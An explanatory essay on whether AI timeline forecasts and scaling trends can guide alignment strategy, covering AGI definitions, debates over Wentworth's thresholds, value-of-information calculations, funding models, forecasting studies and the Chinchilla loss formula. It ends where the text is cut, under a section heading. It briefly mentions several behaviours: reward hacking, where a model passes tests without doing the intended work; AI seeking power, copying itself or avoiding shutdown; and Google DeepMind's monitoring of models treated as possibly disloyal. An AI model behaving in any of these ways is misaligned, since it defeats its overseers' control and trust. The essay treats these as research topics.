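# Whether AI timelines and scaling trends will become clear enough to guide alignment strategy

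## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or of influence on the world. Many forecasters base them on scaling trends, the fairly regular way in which AI systems have improved as developers gave them more computing power, more data and better methods. Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment researchers want methods that are ready before AI becomes powerful enough to do irreversible damage, and that fit the systems developers will be building by then. Nobody can currently predict that date or the design of those systems with much confidence. It is an open question whether better measurements will reduce that uncertainty in time to help.

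### One researcher's choice

A researcher with a new doctorate might have two job offers. One is from a team that tests oversight techniques on today's language models and gets an answer from each experiment within months. The other is from a small group developing a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. Its members think they need about ten years before anyone can use the theory to build a safer system.

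Alignment research includes both empirical work on current systems and "foundational" work on theories of agency and decision-making. These are two of the five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found in a survey of the literature, cited in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024). According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), empirical work has come to dominate, and much of it uses language models because they are the most generally capable systems available.

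Google DeepMind faced a version of the same choice in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The plan distinguishes "anytime" safeguards, which a developer could put in place whenever they become necessary, from foundational research that could take many years but might eventually make AI safer. Google DeepMind chose the anytime safeguards because very capable AI might arrive before 2030, and developers would then need safeguards they could use. It still thinks longer-term research is worth funding, including agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods. Its choice therefore suits a company that releases models, and the researcher with two offers need not make the same one.

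Theoretical work on alignment will be unfinished if AI becomes dangerous in four years, but given twenty it may produce something better than any patch on a current model. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the usual reasoning that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if timelines are short. The choice between theory and work on current models also depends on how much future systems resemble present ones. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) notes that some scholars may expect future systems to be so different from today's that present research will not apply to them.

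Forecasts of AI progress won't resolve other unknowns that matter, such as whether the theory will work at all and which job the researcher would do better.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages, three of which matter most here.

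In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Its average error is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. After each wrong prediction, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly, and over billions or trillions of examples the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

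Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model makes its own attempts at a task, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The reward can come from people's judgements of the answers or from a program. Using a program requires a verifiable task, which is one whose success a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

Developers can also use more compute while the model is answering. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it replies. Longer reasoning takes more compute but often solves harder problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from RL and other training after pretraining, and from compute used while answering.

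The mixture matters for alignment because pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write, while RL teaches it to do whatever earns the reward. A program can earn the reward by passing its tests without doing what its author wanted.

### What alignment research tries to achieve

Supervision gets harder as models improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. A brilliant move may look like a mistake. An overseer may find a research plan or a large piece of software just as hard to judge, and a wrong verdict there could do much more harm.

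One response is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. Two copies of a model might each look for flaws in the other's answer and explain them to a human judge, who then only has to follow the argument. Researchers must also get models to behave well in situations that training did not cover, so they search for cases that cause failures and train the models on those.

Google DeepMind plans for these measures to fall short. As a second line of defence, it treats the model somewhat like an employee who may be disloyal. It restricts the model's access, has a system that is cheap to run monitor everything the model does, and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive reviewer. Interpretability researchers also try to work out what the network computes, so that people need not rely on behaviour alone.

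The experimental team in the example works on problems like these. The theorists hope to find principles that would hold for any capable agent, regardless of how it was trained.

### What a timeline is

A timeline is best stated as a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a specified level of capability. Let F(t) be the probability that AI has reached that level by year t. The median is the year when F(t) passes 50%. A ten-year project that begins now has a probability of 1 − F(now + 10) of finishing before AI reaches that level.

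The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, shows how much a single date leaves out. He reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. His distribution gives a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, so a theory that takes ten years to develop and is begun in late 2026 has roughly one chance in four of being ready in time. Ord's own median is 2038, which makes the theory's chances better than even. The two forecasts differ partly because the men have different views about AI and partly because they are forecasting different things.

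### What "AGI by 2030" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, but exact definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists several in current use. Two others come from forecasting work. Katja Grace and colleagues ask AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" in a large survey, and the analyst Ajeya Cotra forecasts "transformative AI". The table compares five thresholds.

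| Threshold | What must be true | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, after OpenAI's charter | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level | Sarma and colleagues |
| Exceptional AGI | AI matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
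| Transformative AI (Cotra) | AI has an impact comparable to the industrial revolution | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
| Transformative AI (Ord) | AI changes civilisation: for instance, it could take over if misaligned, or it has doubled the pace of technological progress | Ord |

A system could reach Exceptional AGI in 2030 and still be unable to mend a roof, in which case high-level machine intelligence would not have arrived. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued current systems are already AGI, while *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to a scale that puts the same class of systems at its lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

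Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor." Careful readers also mix up the definitions. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft their text and then checked it, describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom and sets a lower bar than the one used for the 2047 date.

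People who agree on a definition of AGI can still interpret it differently. When *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts about AGI, one participant pointed out that a system that "matches or outperforms" people at their work could be one that is able to do the work or one that is already doing it throughout the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. There can be long gaps between these stages. For example, American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after factories began adopting it, although software spreads much faster. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

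The capability stage matters most for alignment, since a model inside a laboratory could do great harm before any employer has bought it. Ord picks his threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and Robert Wiblin, introducing a conversation with him, describes it as "the deadline for alignment". That phrase fits the part of Ord's definition about AI that could take over better than the part about AI that has already doubled the pace of progress, which may come some years after a deadline has passed.

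Vague thresholds make a forecast less useful, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) warned, but not useless. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley can sensibly pack for fog, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it.

### The date and the training method

People often talk as if short timelines meant "today's methods, scaled up" and long timelines meant "something new". One reason is that if AI arrives soon, researchers will have had little time to replace present methods. Over a longer period, methods may change a great deal. Nine years before Ord wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer, the network design behind them, existed. People who think scaling is enough also tend to expect AGI both early and in a familiar form. Sarma and colleagues consider whether scaling is enough to be arguably the central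 dispute in AGI forecasting.

Still, the arrival date doesn't determine what kind of system transformative AI will be. Suppose chips and electricity become scarce, progress slows, and transformative AI arrives in 2045 from a descendant of today's language models. The experimental team would have worked on the right kind of system, even though the date was late. Or suppose that in 2031 a laboratory finds a different learning method that quickly overtakes all others. The theory would then be unfinished, and the experiments would have been on the wrong kind of system.

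Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes separate assumptions about dates and methods. It assumes that dates are uncertain and that developers will stay within the current paradigm of large-scale computation and data, learning and search, and algorithms that use them more efficiently. The paper considers two ways the second assumption could fail. If present methods stall, much of the research becomes less relevant, but the danger also decreases, and the plan fails "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans no longer apply and Google DeepMind would have to rethink its whole approach. A forecaster watching only the date might have trouble telling these two futures apart before the new method appeared.

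The method can also change while the paradigm stays the same. A model that gets most of its ability from human text poses different problems from one that gets it from RL on verifiable tasks, even if both reach the same score in the same year.

### Two senses of "clear enough"

In the more obvious sense, a timeline becomes clear when the distribution narrows. How narrow it must be depends on the decision. Suppose that in late 2026 new evidence shrinks a forecast from "2028 to 2060" to "2033 to 2039". Even with this large gain in knowledge, a researcher considering a ten-year theory would not know whether it could be finished in time, though the forecast would be precise enough for someone planning a three-year experiment. Ord doubts that waiting will help much, because he thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us.

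In the other sense, the distribution stays wide but the best action no longer depends on it. One commenter, replying to Ord in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *broad timelines*, expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out long, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if they turn out short. If that is correct, and nothing is lost by starting with the short-timelines work, the researcher can take the experimental job without settling the date. Information about the date would then have no value, in the sense that it would not improve the decision.

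Those conditions are far from certain. Ord lists projects that pay off only after years, such as founding a research field or doing foundational research, and some of them grow in a way that short projects do not. A researcher who always chooses work that will be useful soon never starts one. So the claim that the date no longer matters needs separate evidence of how well results carry over from one kind of system to the next and how much is lost by starting late.

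Both senses also apply to the training method. Evidence might show which method will produce transformative AI, or researchers might find techniques that work for all the likely methods.

### From measurement to decision

The first kind of evidence that could clarify timelines and scaling trends is about inputs to AI development, such as training compute and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, if a laboratory uses four times as much compute, with methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute increases eightfold.

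Measured outputs include loss, benchmark scores and time horizons. Loss is the closest of these to the training process. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other outcome, to model size, data and compute. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

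Forecasters extend these trends until they reach some threshold, such as the score or horizon at which AI could take over a research laboratory's work. They have to choose that threshold by judgment, because no known law links scores or horizons to that ability. They also have to allow for AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up the development of further AI. If this factor is large enough, AI systems start to drive the research that improves them, and a trend from the years when people did all the research may no longer hold.

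Errors can enter at any of these steps. Compute is comparatively easy to observe, but Sarma and colleagues call it a crude guide because the same amount can produce different capabilities. They also say it is unclear how loss and benchmark scores relate to general intelligence, and warn that a benchmark loses its meaning once developers train towards it.

Sarma and colleagues point out that people who accept identical forecasts can reasonably act differently, because they have different aims, options and tolerance for risk. A laboratory that needs a safeguard for its next model has little use for a theory due in 2036, however likely it is that 2036 will be soon enough. The researcher with two offers has more freedom to choose, and so has more to gain from knowing which forecasts to trust.

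## When better information would change an alignment plan

A better forecast helps the researcher with two job offers only if it could change which job they take. Some people in AI safety doubt that any realistic forecast would change plans for most alignment work. Others have tried to calculate the value of a better forecast.

### The case that timelines rarely matter

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a team would need about 18 months to build the best alignment idea available, run basic tests and deploy it. He thought the true figure was probably under six months, but added the rest because people underestimate how long projects take. If AGI is more than 18 months away, he argued, nobody needs to start building yet, and researchers should work on improving their understanding and finding better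 ideas. That work could be theoretical, though he allowed that experiments might be the best way to improve understanding.

Wentworth set a longer threshold, about five years, for hiring and training. A research group might have to choose between a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study and an experienced one who can contribute now but has little room to improve. If AGI was more than five years away, he favoured large investments in recruiting and mentoring. He thought that whether it was 10, 30 or 100 years away might matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival but would change few decisions.

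When Thane Ruthenis asked in the comments where the 18 months came from, Wentworth replied that complicated software projects generally take about that long, and that a competent team that needs more time has usually run into an unsolved research problem. So the figure is a rule of thumb, and the conclusion depends on it. Another commenter, "sudo", asked what would follow if it took five years to bring an alignment idea into production. Wentworth said he would then care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still hardly at all about 30 versus 100.

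By this argument, a forecast matters when AGI might arrive within the lead time of the work. The theorists in the job example have a lead time of ten years, so a forecast that could distinguish AGI in 2032 from AGI in 2045 would matter a great deal to them.

Wentworth would probably object to the example. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from "convergent subproblems", obstacles shared by many approaches, so that solving one helps several approaches straight away. His work on abstraction grew out of thinking about theories of agency, but he thinks it may also be useful for interpretability tools. If foundational research usually produces useful results along the way, a theory that is only half finished when AI becomes dangerous still has some value. Sudo thought that some work, such as defining agency, takes a long time to become useful at all. They exchanged examples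 and intuitions, which aren't enough to settle which pattern is more common in foundational research.

Wentworth's thresholds also have different consequences now than in 2022, when he could say that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that nothing would happen within 18 months. Kokotajlo's more recent forecast has a median of 2030, which is inside the five-year window for training people, and gives a 27% chance by 2028. If both the forecast and the thresholds are right, timelines already matter for hiring and may matter for research too.

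### Replies about the date and the design

Daniel Paleka replied to Wentworth's post that whether AGI takes less than 10 years or 10 to 30 correlates strongly with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones. For example, methods for interpreting transformers might fail completely on another architecture. Paleka thought that, of the insights in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers, only the superposition hypothesis had a chance of carrying over. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

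Wentworth agreed that it is highly relevant which architecture "takes off" first, and said that work on timelines is valuable mainly because it gathers evidence on this. But he considered it a separate question, and thought most forecasters would do more good by studying it directly than by estimating dates.

This concedes a lot. Wentworth would advise the researcher choosing between two jobs to look for a forecast of the method instead of the date.

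Adam Jermyn thought the date AGI arrives helps to predict its architecture, since a late date gives developers time to invent something new. Wentworth replied that causation runs from the architecture to the date, though he would accept that the time the current architecture needs to reach AGI affects whether another architecture gets there first. Jermyn then imagined that humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips. His timeline would lengthen for a reason unrelated to architecture, and researchers would have time to discover designs that are more efficient in theory but far from usable today.

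The direction of causation matters little to the researcher with two offers, because the date is evidence about the architecture either way. But that evidence is indirect, and it becomes less useful once people can see how developers are training their most capable systems. Ruthenis warned that looking for more direct evidence carries a risk, because a well-supported public argument about which architecture will win would also show AI developers what to build.

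Helm-Burger wrote a longer reply, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* (2022), in which he accepted both of Wentworth's thresholds but rejected the conclusion. He expected mainstream research to produce AGI in about 10 years, give or take 5. He also put a 5% chance on a sudden jump within five years, and about 10% on one in the following five. In such a jump, a less conventional project, such as an attempt to copy the workings of the brain, would create a system that can improve itself without much more computing power. He argued that because there might be as little as five years left, mentoring is worth less in expectation, and so is research that needs many steps in sequence.

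His percentages are personal guesses, but his reasoning holds as long as the chance is too large to ignore. It also shows a gap in Wentworth's argument, which treats AGI as either more or less than five years away. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years has to weigh both cases, so it matters whether that chance is 20% or 50%.

Helm-Burger's own priority was a secure, isolated environment for testing models before release. He thought people would need one eventually, so building it early would waste nothing.

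Other commenters asked who would use a forecast. Ivan Vendrov suggested that people discuss timelines so much because many of them use the date to decide whether to work on AI safety at all. These people far outnumber the alignment researchers choosing between approaches. Jacob Cannell, advising people at the start of their careers, pointed out that others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with aircraft. Similarly, if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it probably exists already, and someone who needs five years to produce their first result will be too late to influence the team that builds it.

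Zach Stein-Perlman noted that people in AI policy do find timelines relevant to their decisions. Wentworth was doubtful even about a drastic plan like buying up the chip companies, because he expected new companies to enter the market within about five years. The plan would only start to look sensible if AGI were about that close.

### Putting a number on a forecast

Decision theorists have a standard way of measuring what a forecast is worth. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after the signal arrives, minus the expected utility of the best choice available now:

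VOI = E_s[ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Here *a* is a plan, *s* is the signal, and *U* measures how good the outcome is. The first term averages *U* over the possible signals, assuming the researcher picks the best plan for each one.

In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that timelines are short and a 60% chance that they are long. Plan A is to work on current models, and plan B is a long theoretical project.

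| Plan | Yield if short (40%) | Yield if long (60%) | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |

Without more information, the researcher should choose plan A, which has an expected yield of 6.4. With perfect information, the researcher would choose A if timelines are short and B if timelines are long, for an expected yield of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4. Perfect information therefore raises the expected yield by 3.0, or nearly half.

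Real forecasts are less reliable. Suppose a forecasting team gives the right answer 75% of the time, whichever timeline is true. It will announce "short" 45% of the time, correctly in 30% of all cases (0.4 × 0.75) and wrongly in 15% (0.6 × 0.25). After that announcement, the researcher should raise the probability of short timelines to two thirds, which makes plan A worth 8.0 and plan B 4.3. If the team announces "long", as it will the other 55% of the time, the probability of short timelines falls to 18%, and plan B is worth 7.7 against 5.1 for plan A. Choosing after the announcement therefore has an expected yield of 0.45 × 8.0 + 0.55 × 7.73, or 7.85, which is 1.45 more than choosing without the forecast.

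If the researcher also has a plan C, which yields 8 on either timeline, the forecast becomes worthless even though it is as accurate as before. If the team announces "short", plan A only matches plan C, and if it announces "long", plan B does slightly worse than plan C. The forecast would change the decision only if it pushed the probability of short timelines above 67% or below 14%. A team that was right 90% of the time could do that, and its forecast would be worth about 0.8.

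Confidence can also make a forecast worthless. If the researcher again has only plans A and B to choose from and starts out 90% sure that timelines are short, they should still be 75% sure of it after the 75% team announces "long". Plan A is the better choice whenever the probability of short timelines is above about 38%, so the researcher would choose it whatever the team announced. By their own estimate, they have no reason to consult the team, even if that estimate is badly wrong.

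The formula also leaves out any value the plans lose while the researcher waits for the team to report. A loss of just under a fifth of their value would cancel the gain of 1.45.

It is unclear how much real alignment work resembles plan C. Helm-Burger's testing environment is meant to resemble it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* mentions that work aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if there is more time. But it also gives examples that favour one timeline. Detailed plans for using techniques that are ready now look best if timelines are short, and a strong AI safety community in China looks more valuable if they are long. The yields in the example stand for leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline is correct. Nobody has measured these yields for real projects.

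### What a funder would gain

A model with two timelines and three plans is small enough to work out by hand. A funder has to decide how much to spend in every year until AGI arrives, and Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much larger model for that decision.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagine a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money intended for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. An S-shaped curve then converts preparedness into Q(t), the probability that things go well if AGI arrives at time *t*. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximises

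U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the timeline and *d* is a discount rate, which allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Because of the S-shape, extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the curve. A funder who starts far down the left-hand tail may do better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part.

Under Cook and Corlouer's best guesses, the funder should have spent between 5% and 35% of its money each year for the rest of the 2020s, depending on the timeline and on how hard safety is. It actually spent at most 3%. The timeline made the most difference if safety is hard. In that case, the best rate was about 35% a year with a median of 2030, but only about 5% or 6% with a median of 2050. Other models give very different answers. In the one described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best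 rate doesn't exceed 5% a year even on an aggressive timeline.

Two months later, Cook (2022) used the model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to study the value of knowing the date. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one from the forecasting website Metaculus (median 2039). In his scenario, a funder who is certain of one timeline becomes certain of the other and changes the spending schedule to suit. Cook calculated how much better the new schedule is than the old one, assuming the new belief is right.

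In the main version of the model, the gains are 20% for a change of mind in one direction and 35% in the other. In an alternate version, where a group chooses between building capacity, for instance by training and hiring, and using it up on urgent work, the gains are 18% and 45%. In his summary, Cook rounds these to 20% and 40% and assigns the larger gain to a funder who moves from the medium timeline to the short one. In his discussion, he seems to imply the opposite, writing that people who are very confident of short timelines have more to gain. The sizes of the two gains are therefore safer to rely on than the direction assigned to each.

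Cook found little or no gain when the funder's credence in the short timeline moves by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moves from 40% to 60%. A single new data point on a trend would probably not move a careful forecaster further than that. Trends could still matter to a funder if many pieces of evidence point the same way, or if one piece settles a major question.

Cook's percentages measure how much a funder gains from a change of mind once it has happened, whereas the value of information in the formula above is what the funder can expect to gain beforehand. To calculate that, the funder would have to multiply each gain by the chance of changing their mind in that way, and someone who is certain puts that chance at zero. In the napkin example, a researcher who is certain that timelines are long and then learns that they are short goes from 2 to 10 by switching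 plans, a gain of 400% from a forecast they would have expected to be worth nothing. Cook's 20% to 45% is therefore closer to a ceiling on what a funder could expect to gain from better timeline forecasts than to an estimate of it.

Nearly all the inputs are guesses. The base model has around 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook, who supplied the estimates, says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each and sometimes no more. Cook and Corlouer give ranges that they are 90% confident in, and these are wide:

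| Parameter | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money available at the start | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Current growth of that money per year | 20% | 5% to 40% |
| Discount rate per year | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Exponent for returns to research spending | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

An exponent of 0.3 means that doubling research spending makes research grow 1.23 times as fast. The model's starting budget was based on an estimate that the whole effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion. More than half of this belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the model came out.

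The guess about how quickly research goes out of date directly affects the choice between theory and experiments. Cook and Corlouer estimated that 1% to 30% of current research on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. They settled on a loss of 3% a year, which they matched to the optimistic end of that range, but they spread the loss over 38 years when 2050 was only 28 years away. The correct figure for the optimistic end is about 4% a year, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the guess itself.

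The model also leaves out research funded by others, which its makers consider its biggest weakness. It omits any help that alignment researchers get from AI, too. Its makers expected this to make little difference, but that depends on how much AI will speed up research.

Two of the findings make it less important to forecast the date early. Cook pointed out that the community was spending less than it should even under the medium timeline, so funders had reason to spend faster whichever timeline they believed. Cook and Corlouer also found large gains from what they call a fire alarm, a moment shortly before AGI when the funder learns exactly when it will arrive. Utility is 36% higher than with no alarm if the funder can then spend 10% of the money over six months, and 56% higher if they can spend 20% over a year. These gains are about as large as those from switching from one timeline to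 the other years in advance. However, Cook and Corlouer assume that the alarm always sounds and is never false, and no actual indicator of AI progress is certain to be that reliable.

### Which events would change people's estimates

Cook's model takes the evidence as given and estimates its value. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asked people which future events would change their minds.

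For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or on risks to humanity's survival, and three were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. The interviewers asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The team wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers.

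Eight superforecasters first judged the questions in about a minute each. The team then picked 13 questions for closer study, including two popular ones from Metaculus, and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts also rated a selection, with four to six of them answering each question. In a further round, superforecasters rated another eight popular questions from forecasting websites and another two from the interviews.

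For each question, a forecaster estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if the event happened. From these the team calculated a "percentage of maximum", the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove:

percentage of maximum = [ H(U) − E H(U | C) ] / H(U)

*U* is extinction, *C* is the answer to the question, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. An answer that revealed whether AI will cause extinction would score 100%.

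Useful questions can have low scores. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, and would raise that estimate to 15% if an event happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The event has an even chance of happening. Most people would call whether it happens an important question, but the question's score is about 4.5%.

The table gives a selection of the average scores that McCaslin and colleagues report.

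| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, free movement, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
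| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on compute is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
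| A popular question about language models and chess | 2030 | 0.00% | not asked |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The popular questions were at a disadvantage because nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. Still, the result suggests that people who follow AI forecasts spend a lot of attention on questions whose answers would hardly change their view of the risk.

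The individual rankings are much less reliable. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% average score for the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life. This person gave the event a 0.5% probability but, if it happened, would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without this forecaster, the average would be about half a percent. None of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant.

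The superforecasters' starting estimates of extinction risk also changed. Their average rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up in early 2024, because two of the seven who took part had roughly quadrupled their estimates. For most of the questions, a positive answer would have changed the group's estimate by less than this increase.

A larger problem for anyone planning alignment work is that the study's target question was about extinction by 2100, not about when transformative AI will arrive. An event with a low score could therefore still reveal a lot about timelines. For example, the superforecasters gave a 53% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and said, on average, that this would not change their estimate of extinction risk. Yet it would resolve a large part of the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. The study can't show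 whether loss, time horizons or compute growth is the best guide to timelines, but somebody could repeat the interviews with "transformative AI by 2037" in place of extinction.

The percentage of maximum also measures changes in belief, while the value-of-information formula measures improvements in decisions. A researcher might double their estimate of extinction risk and keep doing the same work. Learning that the next generation of models will use a new architecture might make half of that work obsolete without changing their risk estimate.

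The experts expected questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070 to be much more informative than questions that resolve by 2030 (average scores of 5.9% and 0.63%, p = 0.043). If they are right, much of the evidence that would change their minds will arrive after some of them expect AI to have become dangerous.

### What moves sceptics and what moves the worried

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a second project, which it calls an adversarial collaboration. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find the sources of their disagreement. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

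The sceptics and the worried group barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't the reason they had changed their estimates.

The worried participants' most informative questions tended to be about alignment and whether research on it was succeeding. Sceptics cared more about whether lethal technologies were developed and whether AI was shown to seek power in harmful ways. They generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would take a real-world demonstration seriously. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which make up most public discussion of timelines, did little to explain the disagreement.

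Both groups thought powerful AI was likely, with a median forecast of about a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what happens next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A better forecast of the first powerful systems would leave most of that gap in place.

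Whether evidence raises or lowers people's estimates of the risk can depend on small details. In *Conditional Trees*, experts thought extinction more likely if AI shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader of the forum summary asked why such a warning wouldn't reduce the danger by frightening governments into action. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that they may have expected this kind of harm to provoke little response. But when the adversarial collaboration asked about a series of warning incidents that killed many people or did great damage, the worried group said its estimate of the risk would go down.

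One of the best questions the two groups found was whether, by 2030, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar body would report that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a report would alarm the sceptics, while the worried group would be reassured if AI progressed for years without one. FRI expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. If the researcher takes the theorists' job now and the answer comes only in 2030, they will be about four years into a ten-year project by then.

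## From training compute to loss, and from loss to abilities

Researchers can predict loss better than any other measure of AI progress. When developers train a larger model on more text, its loss is usually close to the value extrapolated from smaller experiments. To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, researchers also have to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, and those predictions are far less reliable.

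### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. N is the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable weights. D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, in the training text. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

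E is the loss that would remain if the model and its training text were both unlimited. It is above zero because nobody can be sure which word follows "she ordered the", however much they have read. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face.

A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, since a small network can't represent every pattern in language even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β control how quickly these terms shrink as parameters and text increase. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so ten times as many parameters divide the size term by about 2.2, and ten times as much text divides the data term by about 1.9.

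A developer with a fixed compute budget has to balance model size against the amount of training text, because increasing one doesn't reduce the loss term that depends on the other. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so doubling the size of the model leaves enough compute for only half as much text.

### How to divide the compute

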